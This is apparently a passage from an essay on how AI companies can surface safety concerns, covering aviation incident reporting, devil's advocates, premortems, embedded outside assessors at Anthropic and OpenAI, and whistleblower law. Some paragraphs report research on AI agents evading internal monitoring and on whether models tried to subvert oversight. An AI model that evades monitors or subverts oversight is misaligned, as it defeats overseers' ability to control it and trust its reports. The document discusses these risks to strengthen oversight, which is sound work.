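AI companies have created some similar roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and a board committee can reverse their decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and release decisions, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is one of the decision-makers or a check on them. An officer who shares responsibility for the launch date is in much the same position as NASA's old safety staff.

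An authority that can stop launches also comes under pressure. If it stops ten launches and only one of the models had a serious flaw, it will seem to have been wrong nine times, and nobody will see the accident it prevented. Judging it by results alone would teach it to approve everything. It is better to have outsiders review its reasons, both for stopping launches and for allowing them.

### Reporting a mistake without losing a license

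In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it still runs. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a report, and NASA's analysts may call back with questions. The analysts then remove everything that identifies the reporter, add the report to a public database and alert the industry to urgent hazards.

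The FAA also won't fine a pilot or suspend a license for a violation if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred. The time limit encourages pilots to report before they know whether anyone noticed, and the exclusions keep reckless pilots from using reports to avoid penalties.

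NASA has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust the system. There is no good estimate of how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. NASA warns users of the database that the reports can't show how common a hazard is, and Edmondson found the same problem with hospital error counts.

An AI version would suit events like Anthropic's discovery that some of its bioweapon filters had been off for months. A neutral body could remove the names and tell other developers to check their own filters. But protecting the person who reported the problem would be much harder. Thousands of pilots might have misread a given approach, but perhaps only six people know that a monitor failed during a particular training run. The details that make the report useful would identify the company, and probably the employee.

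Immunity also protects people only from whoever grants it. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an AI researcher is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. Some airlines have dealt with this by agreeing with the FAA and their unions not to discipline staff over most honest reports. An AI company could make the same promise without waiting for a regulator.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

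Hotlines don't help when everyone on a team believes the same wrong thing, because nobody has anything to report. A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option even if they privately agree with it.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had small groups discuss a problem with a member who either sincerely disagreed or had been told to disagree. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's own opinion. In a related study from the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, which resembles defensive bolstering. Listening to a devil's advocate may make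 people feel that they have considered the other side.

Groups whose members all favor one option tend to look for information that supports it. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

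Assigning someone to argue against a plan can still be better than having no criticism. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. A manager whose staff all agree should first look for someone who disagrees, perhaps on another team, and appoint a devil's advocate only if that fails. For example, a group that thinks its lie detector for AI models works could invite a researcher who has publicly doubted it. That researcher must have a job to return to that doesn't depend on the group's goodwill.

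### Imagining the failure first

In a premortem, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, a leader asks the team to imagine that its project has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes privately writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons. Writing privately stops the first speaker from setting the agenda. Because everyone has been asked to find flaws, a junior member who names one seems less disloyal than if she had raised it unprompted.

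The best-known claim for premortems goes beyond the evidence. In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which measured the number and type of reasons people gave but not whether they were correct. The study also found that the effect depended on treating the outcome as certain, not on whether people placed it in the past or the future.

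Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than general criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been overconfident, and the study could not measure how well the plan would have worked.

An AI safety team could test with little effort whether premortems improve its forecasts. Members would estimate the probability that an experiment will succeed before and after the premortem, then score both estimates once the result is known. If the later estimates are no more accurate than the earlier ones after 50 experiments, the premortem is probably only making people more pessimistic.

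### Assessors with desks inside the company

All these methods rely on the organization to listen to its own staff. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and internal data and some right to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it lets outsiders examine the information and share their conclusions.

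Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), though it could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August report.

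OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors, each with a separate agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, on terms it set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

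| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, nearly as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Each writes its own report; Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
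| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Disclosing the limits | METR can reveal that Anthropic redacted something and whether it mattered | Both can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |
| Delay | METR published its study of research speed a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay before publication |

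Transluce says that its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from its pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

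Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that, under its terms, it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it could also keep important bad news out of a report. An engineer's remark that someone switched off a monitor last month may be the most useful thing an assessor hears, yet it could be hard to prove without OpenAI's help. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

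Redactions limit what the public learns more than what the company learns. Transluce will give its complete findings to the board committee that can reverse decisions by OpenAI's leaders, and it can also raise disputes about access with that committee. If the committee is willing to act, it could stop a release over an embarrassing result that outsiders never read, but the public would have to trust the committee.

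A partly redacted report can still be informative if readers know what is missing. In its study of research speed, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

### What assessors have changed so far

METR's earlier work at OpenAI is the clearest sign that outside assessors can improve a company's practice. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes how one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs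 for its most capable models, though it might have made this change without the review.

Narrow access makes a reassuring result much harder to interpret. One claim Apollo is due to assess is that models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. Suppose there were 20 attempts among a million sessions and the assessors could search a random 5 percent of them. Even if they recognized every attempt they saw, the chance of their finding none would be

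0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Apollo says OpenAI narrowed an AI safety pilot, which may prevent a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4).

Assessors need specific claims to check as well as better access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify or refute, and that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is immature. An assessor who can check whether a monitor was running still can't audit a statement that risk is "acceptable" until the company says what would make it unacceptable. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence to be public, so that researchers can debate what it means instead of relying on a few people's private judgment.

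### Whether assessors can afford to be frank

Depending on developers also puts evaluators under pressure to show impact. A developer might not invite an evaluator back after a harsh report, and without access the evaluator has little to show donors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. The last point is the hardest to answer. Amodei has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

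The best experimental evidence on this kind of dependence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less.

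The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, Transluce and METR risk losing access and goodwill instead of a fee. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic. OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends, which is a legitimate way to exclude security risks but could also be used to exclude awkward people.

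So far the assessors have not behaved as if they were afraid. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its warning threshold, and Apollo complained about OpenAI while its pilot was still under way. However, outsiders would not know if an assessor had decided not to ask a question.

Working with several companies should help assessors, because losing one company would be less damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. A stronger protection, modeled on Gujarat, would have a public body or common fund assign assessors and a second team repeat some of their work. Without such rules, it can be hard to tell an assessor from a contractor, as with Goodfire. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also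 cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What the law protects

An employee who has tried every internal route may have to go to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate.

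Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. The monthly updates address a common failure of hotlines, where the sender never learns whether anyone read the message.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer who happens to notice a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside safety group. OpenAI alleges that the researchers it dismissed in October did this.

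The European Union's protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2, 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If someone is penalized after reporting a breach, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. People may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025.

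Both laws work best when a company has clearly broken a rule. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Vague commitments also weaken whistleblower protection. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing, an employee who thinks it should have paused can't point to a broken promise.

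### How companies score on risk culture

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent. On risk culture, meaning whether staff think about risk in their daily work, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or lower.

| What the framework promises | Highest score | Low scores |
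|---|---|---|
| Everyday awareness of risk | NVIDIA, 75% | 8 of 12 at 10% or below |
| People whose role is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 7 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Internal audit of AI risks | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 at 0% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | Nobody above 0% | 12 of 12 at 0% |

Some companies did much better on protecting people who speak up. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 percent. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation.

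These scores are based on written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. Anthropic received half marks for risk culture because it has compulsory security training, and xAI received half marks for saying it might survey its employees. Neither measure shows whether an engineer would feel able to tell a vice president that a test was worthless. Companies with less capable models may also find it easy to make promises they don't expect to have to keep.

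Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's risk assessments since the zeros for non-interference were assigned, so a company's practice can improve before its written policy does. Companies can also weaken their written commitments. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Even an imperfect written commitment has some value, because staff can cite it in an argument with a manager. To learn about the culture itself, someone would have to survey employees anonymously, team by team.

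### Cost, delay, leaks and ritual

Most of these designs take few resources to run. A premortem takes an hour. METR's study at Anthropic needed little more than one staff interview a week. An independent safety authority takes more, because it needs engineers good enough to argue with the people building the models, and such engineers are scarce.

Delay is a more serious objection. If stopping a launch for a week costs a company $20 million and releasing a flawed model would do $1 billion of damage, a stop is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 2 percent chance that the model has a flaw a week's work would fix. A cautious authority could see a chance that high in almost any model. One answer is to let a stop lapse after a week unless the authority explains in writing what it still needs to learn. Griffin's 2006 argument that a delay now can create a worse rush later also deserves some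 weight.

Companies have good reason to fear leaks, because a rival or a thief could use what an assessor learns about training. OpenAI provides on-site devices for this reason. But poor channels for raising concerns can make leaks more likely, because an employee who can't take a concern to a board committee or a regulator has more reason to send files to a friend at another organization.

The hardest problem is keeping a channel for dissent from becoming a ritual, because it can be cheap, quick and secure and still change nothing. NASA had many formal reviews before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. A company could test its channels by planting known problems, such as a deliberate error in an evaluation, and counting how many reach the person who decides whether to launch. If 12 of 20 get through in a year, the rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 21 points. That estimate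 is imprecise, but it is more informative than knowing that the company has a hotline. The people running the test would have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted error, and staff should know that such tests happen, or they may feel tricked.

### Choosing a design for the failure at hand

After a bad surprise, a company should find out where information stopped being passed on before it chooses a remedy. Otherwise, it may adopt whichever remedy is most visible.

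| Where the information stopped | What could help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| An employee was afraid to tell her manager | A confidential channel to someone else, with a promise of no discipline | A stricter launch review |
| Everyone on the team believed the same thing | A colleague who sincerely disagrees; a premortem | A hotline |
| The warning weakened on its way up | A safety authority that hears from engineers directly | Whistleblower law |
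| Leaders understood the warning and went ahead | A board or regulator that can overrule them | A devil's advocate |
| The public report left out a doubt | An assessor who reads the private version and can publish | A more open team culture |
| The test measured the wrong thing | A better test, with scored forecasts of what it predicts | Any channel that only passes on its results |

The last row is easy to overlook. If an honesty benchmark actually measures general ability, the company will be wrong about how honest its model is, even if staff report the scores promptly, managers listen carefully and assessors confirm every number. A hotline helps only if someone already knows that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

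An outside assessor also cannot make it safe to disagree in a team meeting. A fellow who is afraid to contradict her mentor may be even more careful when a stranger is taking notes. The assessor might hear her doubts in a private interview, but under terms like Apollo's it might not be able to publish them. Her mentor could do more by asking for objections before giving his own opinion, and by changing his mind in front of the group when an objection is right.
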